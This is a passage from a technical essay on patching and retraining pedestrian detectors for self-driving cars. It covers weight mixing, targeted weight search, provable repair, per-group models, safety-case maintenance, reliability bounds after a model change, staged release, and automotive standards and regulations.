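patched weight = (1 − a) × old weight + a × fine-tuned weight

Developers try several values of *a* on held-out data from both the weak task and the tasks they want to protect, and keep the value with the best average accuracy. Trying another value requires no further training. The two sets of weights must share part of their training, so developers can't expect this to work on two networks trained separately from scratch.

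The toy model from earlier sections, with a day loss of x² and a night loss of (1 − x)², shows why mixing can help. Suppose the old model trained only on day scenes, so x = 0, and fine-tuning on night scenes moves it to x = 1. Mixing the two with *a* = 0.25 lowers the night loss by 0.44 and raises the day loss by only 0.06. Small changes do little harm here because the old model minimized the day loss. If the old model had instead been a compromise at x = 0.5, moving a quarter of the way to 1 would lower the night loss by 0.11 and raise the day loss by 0.14.

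Ilharco and colleagues tested PAINT on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. They patched a large version of the model separately for each of nine tasks on which CLIP was weak, including classifying traffic signs and satellite photographs. Accuracy on these tasks rose by 15 to 60 points, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. The ImageNet figure is an average over 1,000 classes, so accuracy on a few of them could have fallen further.

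Another of their experiments is closer to repairing a slice. CLIP could mistake a cat for a dog if someone stuck a note reading "dog" on it. The researchers patched the model using images to which software had added wrong class names, then tested it on 110 real photographs of objects with misleading notes. Accuracy on the photographs rose by 41 points, while ImageNet accuracy again fell by less than a point.

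Smaller models are harder to patch because fine-tuning changes them more. The difference was clearest when Ilharco and colleagues fixed the nine tasks one after another in a network that needs about a twelfth of the large network's computation. They averaged accuracy on the repaired tasks with accuracy on ImageNet. Fine-tuning without mixing lowered this average by 4.6 points, while mixing after each repair raised it by 11 points. In the large network, a single patch trained on all nine tasks raised the average by 15.8 points, within half a point of using a specialised model for each task. PAINT also worked less well on ResNets than on transformers of similar size. A detector small enough to run in a car may therefore lose more when patched than the large version of CLIP did.

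The way developers choose *a* also matters. Suppose they produced the invented night repair by fine-tuning the old detector, and mixing gives these results:

| *a* | Recall at night | Recall for wheelchair users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old version) | 80.0% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.25 | 85.0% | 84.5% | 84.75% |
| 0.5 | 88.0% | 82.5% | 85.25% |
| 0.75 | 89.5% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| 1 (fine-tuned version) | 90.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% |

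The average is best at *a* = 0.5, but the score for wheelchair users drops by 2.5 points there. If no slice may drop by more than two points, the developers would choose 0.25 and keep half of the improvement at night. They should then confirm the result on fresh data.

Mixing has also worked on detectors. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained detectors on narrow sets of classes. They then measured coverage, the share of objects outside those sets on which at least one of the detector's top-ranked boxes still landed. Under a strict overlap rule, coverage fell by 5 to 63 points while accuracy on the new classes rose. Two ways of fine-tuning one detector gave the same accuracy on the new classes but differed by 11 points in coverage.

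Bui and colleagues found that mixing back a quarter of the pretrained model (*a* = 0.75) improved coverage in every case they tried, across three detector designs and two kinds of data. It lowered accuracy on the new classes by at most 2.5 points. They mixed both the network's weights and its stored normalisation statistics, which are averages the network uses to rescale its internal signals. Engineers often recompute these statistics from the new data instead. On the one design where Bui and colleagues tested this, recomputing gave about the same accuracy on the new classes as mixing, but 2.2 to 4.8 points less coverage.

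Coverage counts a box even if its label is wrong, so better coverage does not guarantee better recall. As in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the detector kept more of its ability to locate objects than to classify them.

### Searching for a few weights to change

Mixing changes almost every weight, whereas *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) changes only a handful in the final layer. It first uses some misclassified images to calculate how strongly the loss depends on each weight and how much each weight contributes to the output. It then selects the weights that no other weight exceeds on both measures.

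It then uses particle swarm optimisation, which tries many sets of new values at once and repeatedly moves each set towards the best ones found so far. Each set gets a score:

score = (images corrected + 1) / (loss on wrong images + 1) + (images still right + 1) / (loss on right images + 1)

The first term rewards fixing the misclassified images, and the second rewards preserving a sample of 200 images that the network already classified correctly.

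In one experiment, the network often mistook cats for dogs. For each repair, Sohn and colleagues used five of these mistakes, and Arachne selected about five weights on average. They compared Arachne with further training on the same images. The table shows the average effect on 10,000 test images, including 1,000 of cats and 1,000 of dogs.

| Method | Images repaired | Images broken | Net change, cats | Net change, dogs |
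|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 106 | 98 | +84 | −38 |
| Further training | 549 | 452 | +196 | −59 |

Arachne broke far fewer images than further training did, but mainly because it changed less. It broke 0.92 images for each one it repaired, compared with 0.82 for further training. About half of the images it broke showed dogs, so repairing one slice lowered accuracy on dogs by almost four points.

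The side effects of repeated patches also accumulate. When Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to correct 20 mistakes one at a time in a fully trained network, 15 of the corrections succeeded, but accuracy on separate images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%. They recommend such patches as a temporary measure until developers can retrain properly.

*NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) tries to reduce the damage by using the network's training history. It compares copies of the network saved after the last two passes through the training data to find images that went from right to wrong and images that went from wrong to right. It then looks for weights that changed a lot and affect the images that got worse, and excludes those that also matter for the images that improved. It searches for new values for the remaining weights much as Arachne does.

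They also tested repairs aimed at cats mistaken for dogs. The network began with 8,088 of 10,000 test images right, and 339 of its mistakes were on cats. These approximate counts follow from the rates that Tokui and colleagues report:

| Method | Misclassified cats repaired | Correct images broken | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 | 40 | +0.3 points |
| Arachne | 113 | 301 | −1.0 points |
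| Retraining with added images | 59 | 400 | +1.2 points |

NeuRecover caused new errors on only a tenth as many images as retraining, but it corrected less than 5% of the misclassified cats. When the researchers used it to fix mistakes of any kind in the same network, it corrected about 320 images and caused new errors on 330, while retraining corrected 692 and caused new errors on 409. These results may overstate the benefit of retraining, because the original network had not finished training and would have improved with more training anyway. The Arachne results come from the researchers' own implementation, since the original code was not public.

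Tokui and colleagues recommend NeuRecover when a specific failure is critical and engineers have to investigate every new mistake. They recommend retraining when any improvement is welcome and some regressions are acceptable. Fujitsu, where most of them worked, has since tried NeuRecover on a model trained on car images for security applications. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) describe changing NeuRecover's objective to protect one class, which suppressed regressions in that class.

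### Guaranteeing the repair of listed images

A search for a patch may fail to correct the images that prompted it. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) developed a method that either finds the smallest change to a chosen layer that corrects every image on a list or proves that no change to that layer can.

Changing a weight normally alters the values passing through the network and can also switch units in later layers on or off, which makes the result hard to calculate. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two effects by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy never changes and determines which units are on. The second computes the output, and the repair changes one of its layers. For any given image, the output then changes in proportion to the weight changes, so linear programming can find the smallest repair.

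As a simplified example, suppose a detector reports a person whose score is at least zero. It misses a wheelchair user, and the developers want to correct this without losing a pedestrian it already detects. If they can change two weights by *u* and *v*, the scores might be

wheelchair user: −0.3 + 2*u* − *v*

pedestrian: 0.1 − *u* + *v*

Raising the first weight by 0.15 would be enough to detect the wheelchair user, but the pedestrian's score would fall to −0.05. The smallest change that keeps both scores at zero or above is *u* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.1.

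The guarantee covers only the listed images, not accuracy on other images. Sotoudeh and Thakur started with SqueezeNet, a small image classifier that was 93.6% accurate on nine ImageNet classes but only 18.6% accurate on 752 unusually difficult photographs. They tried to repair all 752 by changing one layer at a time. Of the ten layers, seven allowed a complete repair, two provably did not, and the calculation for the last timed out.

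The best repair took about eight minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 points. Fine-tuning until the model got every difficult photograph right took one to three hours and lowered it by 13 to 15 points. The 5.3-point drop is for the layer with the smallest drop on about 500 ordinary images, so the drop on new images might be slightly larger.

The list can also include infinitely many inputs, such as every amount of fog between a clear image and a foggy version of it. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a handwritten-digit classifier in this way for 100 images. Its accuracy on other foggy digits rose from 19.5% to 62.4%, and its accuracy on clear ones fell by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning was less predictable than provable repair. With well-chosen settings, it reached 79.5% on foggy digits and lost 3.2 points on clear ones, but with a different learning rate it lost 31.4 points on clear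 ones.

Its best result came from a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions. The repair made the network follow a safety rule throughout ten sets of situations and corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside them. It caused no errors in another 5,466 situations that the original network had handled correctly, while fine-tuning caused errors in 650 of them.

A developer could put every image in the regression suite on the list, but this would guarantee correct results only for those exact images. The next video frame of the same wheelchair user, for example, would not be covered. The images would also no longer be useful for testing the model.

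### Using a different model for each group

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a way to fix a model without changing its weights. In a bias bounty, outsiders earn rewards for finding groups on which a model does badly. Each submission contains a rule for recognising members of the group and a model that does better on them. If the improvement holds on held-out data, the new version uses the submitted model for that group and the old version for everyone else.

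This avoids the competition that arises when slices share weights. But when groups overlap, a fix for one may undo an earlier fix for another.

Suppose a new test set has 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 1,000 are in night scenes, 400 use wheelchairs, and 100 belong to both groups. The first accepted fix uses a new model for wheelchair users, and the second uses another model at night. The middle three columns show how many people each version detects.

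| Version | Night, no wheelchair (900) | Day, wheelchair (300) | Night, wheelchair (100) | Recall at night | Recall for wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: original | 720 | 240 | 70 | 79% | 77.5% |
| 1: wheelchair fix | 720 | 270 | 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| 2: night fix | 810 | 270 | 40 | 85% | 77.5% |
| 3: wheelchair users return to version 1 | 810 | 270 | 80 | 89% | 87.5% |

The night fix improves recall at night, so the algorithm accepts it. But the night model detects only 40 of the 100 wheelchair users at night, which wipes out the gain from the first fix. The algorithm then checks whether any earlier version did better on a group it has already fixed. Version 1 did better on wheelchair users, so the algorithm sends them all back to version 1. Version 3 therefore checks first whether someone uses a wheelchair, and only then whether it is night.

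With more groups, sending one back can harm another, so the algorithm repeats the check. It accepts a change only if total errors fall by a minimum amount, so it can't loop forever.

Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every group with an accepted fix satisfies

error rate ≤ lowest error rate under any earlier version + ε / group's share of all cases

Here ε is a tolerance that the developers choose. The test cases must be independent and come from the same conditions in which the model will operate. If there are up to U submissions and δ is the acceptable chance of failure, the number of cases must be at least

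N = 65 × ln(2(U + 8/ε³) / δ) / ε³

The guarantee is weak for small groups. Each change in the example reduces total misses by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, and a tolerance of 0.5% is small enough for the algorithm to accept them. But wheelchair users are only 4% of the cases, so their recall could fall 12.5 points below its best level without violating the guarantee. Even this weak guarantee would require about 11 billion test cases for 100 submissions and a 5% chance of failure. Limiting the loss to two points would require more than three trillion.

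These are worst-case figures, and the scheme may work with far less data, but developers who used less would have to rely on ordinary tests of each slice instead of the theorem. The number of submissions hardly matters in the formula. Allowing a million instead of 100 would increase the 11 billion by less than 0.1%.

The guarantee does not protect groups that nobody has submitted, and the scheme can't detect poor performance on people missing from the data. The researchers tested the scheme on census data and in a trial bounty with undergraduates, which are both very different from a driving system.

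A bigger obstacle for a perception model is that the car must recognise a group before it can treat it differently, as with separate thresholds. The car can easily tell when it is dark, but recognising wheelchair users is hard. Suppose a separate program recognises half of the wheelchair users at night, chosen at random. Version 3 would use the better model for 50 of every 100 and detect about 60 of the 100, rather than 80. The real figure would probably be lower, because the detector is also likely to have trouble with the people that program fails to recognise.

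Developers could define the group as "people the program recognises as wheelchair users", which the car can always check. But the guarantee would then not cover wheelchair users the program fails to recognise.

### Which patches are practical for a detector?

| Method | Main cost | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weights | One fine-tuning run and a test of each mix | None | Large classifiers and several detector designs |
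| Searching for weights | A search over a few weights, with little data | None | Mostly small image classifiers |
| Provable repair | Minutes of calculation for small networks | Correct output on every listed input | Small classifiers and a collision-avoidance network |
| A model for each group | Storage for several models and a very large test set | Limited loss for groups already fixed | Census data |

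Newer work extends some of these methods to transformers. *RepTran* (2026) applies search-based repair to them, and *WARP* (2026) develops guaranteed repair for language transformers.

*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could find and correct faults in detectors by editing their weights. The agent repaired seven of 15 faulty detectors. None of its edits lowered the standard detection score, whereas fine-tuning the whole network lowered it for three of the five types of fault. One fault shifted a set of values that should sum to about zero. Two of three agents noticed that the sum was 6.03, saw that the whole excess was in the entry for "background", and subtracted it without needing labelled images. A weakness on wheelchair users is unlikely to leave such a clear trace, because the detector may never have learned to recognise them well.

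Developers can also freeze the detector and train small additional modules. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) does this for detectors that receive corrupted data from a camera or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The modules have no effect before training. Once trained, they can cause regressions like any other change, but removing them restores the original detector exactly.

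For the invented night repair, mixing weights takes the least work to try. If no mix gives a worthwhile improvement at night without harming wheelchair users, the car could run the old detector by day and the new one at night. Daytime results would then stay the same, including those for wheelchair users. The developers would still need to test wheelchair users at night and check what happens at dusk, when the car switches detectors.

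## What must a safety case do when the model changes?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of that evidence comes from tests of one particular version. When developers retrain a car's detector, patch it or pair it with a second one, the car runs software that the old safety case doesn't describe, and someone has to work out which evidence still applies.

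### A small safety case for the detector

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree with the main claim at the top. Narrower claims support each broader one, down to claims that a test or an analysis can support directly. Assumptions and operating conditions appear beside the claims that depend on them.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. Developers define the component's role and the hazards it could contribute to, turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model, justify the data, justify the training, test the model on inputs it was not trained on, and check that it still meets the requirements inside the vehicle. If they find a problem at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is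 Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

The safety case for the invented detector needs only eight claims. Together they support the main claim that missed pedestrians do not create an unacceptable risk on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain. A "demand" is an occasion when the car must respond to a pedestrian to avoid a collision.

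| Claim | Evidence for the old version | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The team knows how the detector can contribute to harm | Hazard analysis | Holds |
| 2. Recall of 95% on dry days, 75% on dry nights, 85% in rain and 80% for wheelchair users is enough | Calculations from braking distances and the car's other sensors | Holds if the rest of the car is unchanged |
| 3. The training data cover the operating conditions | Review of the training set | Review the added images |
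| 4. The detector reaches the required recall | Tests on 10,000 pedestrians | Rerun |
| 5. Dirt, glare and vibration don't push recall below the requirement | Robustness tests | In doubt until rerun |
| 6. The tracker bridges gaps in detection | Tests showing that gaps rarely exceed three frames | In doubt until rerun |
| 7. The planner brakes in time | Simulation and test-track results | In doubt until rerun |
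| 8. The car fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands without a failure | In doubt |

The first two claims still hold because they concern streets and brakes, which don't depend on the detector's weights. Rerunning the tests for the fourth claim gives recall of 96.5%, 90%, 90% and 78%, so the new version meets three requirements but falls two percentage points short for wheelchair users.

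The robustness tests need repeating even if the new version does well on ordinary images, because D'Amour and colleagues' results show that this doesn't guarantee similar performance on degraded ones. The tracker and planner are also at risk because they rely on how the old detector behaved, such as how long its detection gaps lasted or how often a detection with a confidence score of 0.7 was actually a person.

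The eighth claim can hold even if recall is 78%, because recall is measured per person in single images. A car usually has many frames, and several sensors, with which to detect someone in its path before it has to brake.

### Tracing the damage

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, set out a procedure for this kind of review. In the damage phase, engineers recognise a change, mark the parts of the tree it directly challenges, and follow the links to everything else it could affect. In the recovery phase, they choose a remedy, check whether it causes further damage, and repair the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards.

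The rules for following links are deliberately pessimistic. A challenge to a piece of evidence spreads to the claims it supports, and a challenge to a stated condition spreads to every claim beneath it. An engineer then decides which flagged items need work. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for every "no impact" decision, because a wrong one can hide the full consequences of a change. For the detector's hazard analysis, the reason might be that the new version has the same job and the same kinds of output as the old one.

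Their worked example is a control system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. It must respond within five seconds, and an analysis of the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. Timing tests still independently support the claim that the system responds in time, and they leave some room below the five-second limit. The engineers rerun the analysis with a corrected tool and restate the result if it has changed.

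Retraining a detector is a harder case than a small code edit. The slice tests and the field record are different kinds of evidence, but both were collected with the old weights, so retraining calls both into question. The pessimistic rules, which may exaggerate the effect of a small code edit, are about right for retraining.

Safety margins are the other protection Kelly and McDermid recommend. The old version's recall for wheelchair users was five points above the requirement, so the argument could still have held after a small loss, but not after a loss of seven points. But a margin, like any fixed minimum, can also hide a regression. If recall had fallen to 81%, all eight claims could still have held. The safety case therefore needs a ninth claim, that no slice has lost more than its agreed margin since the reference versions.

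To repair the fourth claim, the developers could ask Kelly and McDermid's questions about recovery: whether they can weaken the requirement, narrow the operating conditions, or find more evidence. They can weaken the requirement only if the original calculation was too strict, and that conclusion deserves suspicion if they reach it just after a failed test. They could narrow the operating conditions to exclude night driving, but not to exclude wheelchair users. They might find more evidence if the car's lidar reliably detects the people the camera misses. If none of these options works, the developers have to change the detector again.

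The tree can also omit a dependency, as Kelly and McDermid acknowledge. Suppose the team tested the planner on recorded output from the old detector. The tree doesn't connect those recordings to the detector's weights, so a person or program following its links could leave the seventh claim untouched.

### Automating the search

A real safety case has far more than eight claims. The review *Safety Case Maintenance* found that companies still do this work by hand, which is expensive and error-prone, and that the automated methods in the literature flag more items than a change affects.

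One way to narrow the search is to put the evidence in a form that a computer can check. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) tags the argument and turns each piece of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula, so that a query can highlight what is no longer valid. Its example is a camera-based emergency brake for factory vehicles. In the pedestrian case, the entry "recall for wheelchair users ≥ 80%" would fail as soon as the new test results arrived.

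*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) presents a semi-automated method for analysing how changes affect arguments about whether the data are sufficient, and demonstrates it on a pedestrian detector. The method starts from a change in the inputs the detector must handle, works out the effect on datasets and performance requirements, and recommends what the safety engineer should do. If the company decided to drive on unlit roads, for example, the method could trace the need for more images and new requirements. It is less directly useful when the inputs stay the same and only the weights change.

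In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli went further and proposed connecting the argument to data from the system in operation. In *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli describes a cycle of four steps: identify the uncertain parts of the argument, monitor measurable signs of that uncertainty, analyse how the data affect confidence in each claim, and respond. Some responses could be automatic. If traffic becomes denser than was assumed in the argument, a rule could remove the branch that relied on that assumption. If confidence in a claim drops below a threshold, another rule could send an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence.

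An engineer can know that a claim has failed without knowing how much more dangerous the system has become. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses this by linking each measurement to a model of how accidents happen. An indicator consists of a quantity, a threshold and an amount of exposure, for example at most one runway overrun in a million taxiing operations. For a set of conditions that accounts for 10% of operations, Denney and Pai reduce the exposure to 100,000 operations.

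Applying that arithmetic to a rare group of people would be dangerous. It still allows one failure in a tenth of the exposure, so the allowed failure rate in those conditions is ten times higher. If wheelchair users account for 0.4% of demands, the same scaling would allow the car to fail them at 250 times the overall limit. They need a separate limit, which takes a long time to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that the car fails wheelchair users on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands requires about 30,000 failure-free demands involving them, or about 7.5 million demands in all.

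Denney and Pai are mainly concerned with practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards because nothing has gone wrong. A perception team could do the same by loosening its slice margins after several uneventful releases. But *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies dynamic safety cases to robots that work beside people, reports that practical applications remain scarce. Monitoring is also best suited to gradual, unannounced change, whereas developers know when they will replace a model and can do most of the checking beforehand.

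### When a better component makes the car worse

The tracker and planner may perform worse with a new detector even if it is better overall. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether improving one learned component can harm the components that use its output, even after developers retrain them.

The researchers built a system that finds cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. One network estimates disparity, the shift of each point between the left and right images, and the system uses it to calculate distance. Separate networks then detect cars and pedestrians in the resulting 3D scene. They replaced the disparity network with one trained on a different loss, which reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21, and retrained the detectors. The table shows the standard detection score before and after these changes for two detector designs.

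| Detector | Cars | Pedestrians within 20 m | Pedestrians within 20 m, training on nearby people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | 39.9 → 38.8 | 34.4 → 27.6 | 30.5 → 34.2 |
| Frustum PointNet | 33.6 → 32.8 | 43.0 → 43.1 | 44.1 → 46.1 |

The new disparity network's better average hid a slice-level regression on distant objects. Its error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 for objects within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Most cars in the data were far away, so car detection got worse.

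Pedestrian detection should have improved, since the test covered only people within 20 metres. But the detectors had also trained on distant people, whose outlines were now noisier, and this seems to have harmed what they learned about people in general. When the researchers removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the better disparity network helped both detectors. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so chance might explain the one-point losses for cars, though it is less likely to explain a loss of almost seven points.

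A system can also get worse when an improved network starts making the same mistakes as another, because the component that combines their outputs loses the information it used to get from their disagreements. This threatens any safety case that relies on lidar to detect what the camera misses. A camera detector could miss fewer people overall but more of the people lidar also misses.

Safety monitors, which watch for danger and trigger an emergency stop, have the same weakness. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli) found in experiments on a simulated vehicle that further training could make the driving software safer but the whole vehicle less safe, because the monitor became less effective. For example, the old software might create 100 dangerous situations, of which the monitor catches 95. If the new software creates only 60 but the monitor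 catches 50, the number it misses doubles from five to ten.

The team therefore has to test the tracker, the planner and any monitor with the new detector in place. If it retrains the tracker to suit the new detector, it must test the two together.

### What is the old version's record worth?

The field record is the most expensive evidence in the safety case and the hardest to replace. If a system fails on a share *p* of demands, and the demands are independent, the chance that it handles 30,000 without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/30,000, so a record of 30,000 demands without a failure puts the 95% upper bound on the old version's failure rate at about 1 in 10,000. The bound applies only to the old version, because the new one has not faced any demands.

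One response to a changed model is to discard the previous version's operating record. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, note that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider the old record less relevant after a small change, but still relevant, because small changes can radically reduce reliability but seldom do. It is difficult to quantify how much less relevant the record becomes.

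Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what an assessor can claim from two beliefs. The assessor is confident that the old system's failure probability is at most *b*, with a remaining doubt *a*. The assessor also has confidence *c* that the new system is no worse than the old one. Of all the possibilities consistent with these beliefs, the researchers take the worst. Before the new system has faced any demands, and if *c* is greater than *a*, the probability that it fails on the next one could be as high as

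1 − (*c* − *a*)(1 − *b*)

For the detector, *b* is 0.0001 and *a* is 5%. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, the result is 15%. The result is so high because neither belief limits how bad the new version could be if it is worse, so the calculation allows for it failing every time.

A few successes rule that out. The table gives the worst-case number of failures per 10,000 demands, using the formula that Littlewood and colleagues derived for a new system with its own failure-free record.

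| Failure-free demands for the new version | 90% confident it is no worse | 50% confident it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The old record is therefore valuable only when combined with new evidence. With 90% confidence, 1,000 demands bring the new version close to the old bound. Further demands cannot take the result below 1 in 10,000, because the assessor has said nothing about how much better than that the old version might be. Littlewood and colleagues show that this limit disappears if the old system might be free of faults, which is plausible for some simple protection systems but not for a detector with known weaknesses.

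Each premise needs its own support. The bound on the old version holds only if the demands are independent and come from the conditions in which the car will operate. Even if all 30,000 demands meet that standard, only about 120 would involve wheelchair users if they appear in 0.4% of demands. For that slice, 120 successes give an upper bound of about 2.5% on the failure probability, 250 times the bound for all demands.

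The two versions must also do the same job in the same place. If the company starts driving on unlit roads because of the night repair, the old record doesn't cover those roads.

Slice-level regressions weaken the premise that the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues write a system's failure probability as a sum over types of demand:

failure probability = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + …

Here t is the share of demands of each type, and q is the probability of failure on that type. If no q rises, the new version is at least as good in any mix of traffic. Otherwise, whether it is at least as good depends on the mix.

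Suppose the old version fails on 0.2 in 10,000 demands involving people on foot and 20 in 10,000 involving wheelchair users. The new version cuts the rate for people on foot to 0.15 but raises the rate for wheelchair users to 35. If wheelchair users account for 0.4% of demands and people on foot for the rest, the overall failure rate rises slightly, from 0.28 to 0.29 in 10,000, even though the rate for people on foot falls by a quarter. The overall rate would rise much more outside a hospital, where wheelchair users are more common, and would fall on a street with no wheelchair users.

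An assessor who has seen the fall in recall for wheelchair users could hardly be 90% confident that the new version is no worse. For ordinary bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Retraining has no comparable track record to justify even 50% for a particular detector. If a company has made enough updates, the share that turned out no worse in the field would be a better guide.

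An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one will still be too optimistic if they apply their beliefs about the old version's failure probability to the new one and update them as it succeeds. The new version might match the old one wherever the old one was excellent, and be only good enough to get through the tests wherever the old one was poor. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the worst case after 100,000 failure-free demands is a failure probability of about 1 in 38,000, whereas this method would give about 1 in 112,000.

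### How much has to be redone?

The developers could rebuild the whole case for every release, from the hazard analysis to the field trials. This avoids relying on anyone's judgment that a change has no impact. But it is slow, and engineers who repeat an unchanged hazard analysis every month will probably stop reading it carefully.

Incremental assurance reuses the parts of a safety case that a change has not affected. In conventional software, this can save most of the work, because engineers can trace which parts an edit affects. Much less can be reused after retraining. Of the eight claims in the table, only those about hazards and requirements carry over, and they were not the ones that took the most work to support.

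For a retrained detector, it therefore makes sense to keep the hazard analysis and requirements, with a written reason for keeping them, and to rerun every test that involved the old weights. The team can automate most of the reruns, but not the physical trials. It should also review the whole case periodically, since a long series of reasonable "no impact" decisions can add up to a mistake. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for arguments about change and for "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail. Listing defeaters beside each "no impact" decision would give reviewers a starting point.

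Incremental assurance works much better when the design guarantees that some behaviour is unchanged. For example, if the car uses the new detector only at night, the daytime slice results and the daytime field record still apply in full. This is a strong reason to choose such a design even if a single retrained detector would score slightly higher.

### Silent running, staged release and rollback

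Developers can start collecting road evidence on the new version itself before it controls a car. In silent running, both versions process the same camera images, but only the old version's output reaches the planner, as in the trials that Karpathy described at Tesla. If a small fleet passed 10,000 pedestrians a day and the two versions disagreed as often as in the invented test, reviewers would have about 520 disagreements to check each day. About 40 of the pedestrians would use wheelchairs, so the fleet would need 50 days to pass the 2,000 wheelchair users that a test with a two-point margin requires.

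Silent running tests the new version on real streets at almost no risk to anyone on them. But people whom both versions miss never appear among the disagreements, so the reviewers also need a random sample or a second sensor. The old version is also still driving. If the new one would have braked late, the car doesn't end up where late braking would have put it, and the images that follow aren't the ones the new version would have received. Silent demands are therefore good evidence about detection but much weaker evidence about the eighth claim, which concerns the whole car.

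The remaining evidence can come only from releasing the new version. A staged release puts it on a few cars first, ideally with a trained driver ready to take over. Suppose its true failure probability is 1 in 1,000 per demand, ten times the old bound. Over the first 1,000 demands, the team can expect about one failure, with a 63% chance of at least one. If the whole fleet had received the update and met 100,000 demands before anyone noticed the problem, the team could expect about 100 failures.

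Those first demands count towards the table above only if they resemble later ones. For example, a thousand demands in a dry week provide no evidence of how the model performs in rain. The length of each stage should therefore depend on the number of demands in the most dangerous slices, not on elapsed time or total mileage.

Rollback, which restores the old model, limits how long a regression can do harm. If the team has since retrained the tracker or changed the confidence threshold, it has to restore the earlier tracker and threshold along with the old weights, and reinstate the safety case that covered that combination. A company that has since extended its service to unlit roads must also withdraw from them, because the old model was never safe enough to drive there.

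Knowing when to roll back is harder. Tesla could withdraw version 10.3 within a day because drivers noticed their cars braking for no reason and complained. Drivers don't complain when the car misses a pedestrian on the sidewalk, so the first sign of the fault may be the car failing to see a wheelchair user in its path. Before release, the team should set rollback conditions based on early signs such as late braking, drivers taking over, and people whom lidar detects but the camera misses.

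## What do standards and regulators require when a model changes?

A company usually decides for itself whether to roll back an update, but whether it needs approval to release one depends on the product and the country. Some regulators approve certain changes beforehand, while others act only after something has gone wrong. None of the main regulatory regimes sets a minimum recall for detecting wheelchair users.

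### Voluntary standards for cars

Carmakers follow four main safety standards voluntarily, though customers can demand compliance in a contract and courts may treat the standards as good practice.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Its change process starts with a written request that describes the change and the reason for it. Engineers then work out which specifications, tests and other documents the change affects, and authorised people accept, reject or postpone the change. The most safety-critical systems also need an assessment by people who are independent of the team but may work for the same company.

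A retrained detector can miss more wheelchair users even when its software and chips are working as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards. Under this standard, developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual posture, that expose a limitation of the system. After they modify the system to reduce a risk, they evaluate it again, and keep looking for new triggering conditions once it is on the road.

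ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to machine learning, including retraining after release and the choice of training data. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles, reached its third edition in 2023 and centres on the safety case, the company's argument that its vehicle is safe. After a change, the company works out how the change affects that argument and updates it, and an independent assessor checks the result. The standard comes closest to requiring slice tests, because its long lists of things to consider include vulnerable road users. But the company still chooses the slices and how much worse the model may perform on each.

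### UN rules on software updates

In countries that use type approval, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN regulations set many of the conditions for approval and are binding in the countries that apply them.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. Its definition of an update, reproduced in Glama's *UN R156*, includes changes to configuration parameters as well as new software. New detector weights would therefore count as an update, and a new confidence threshold might too.

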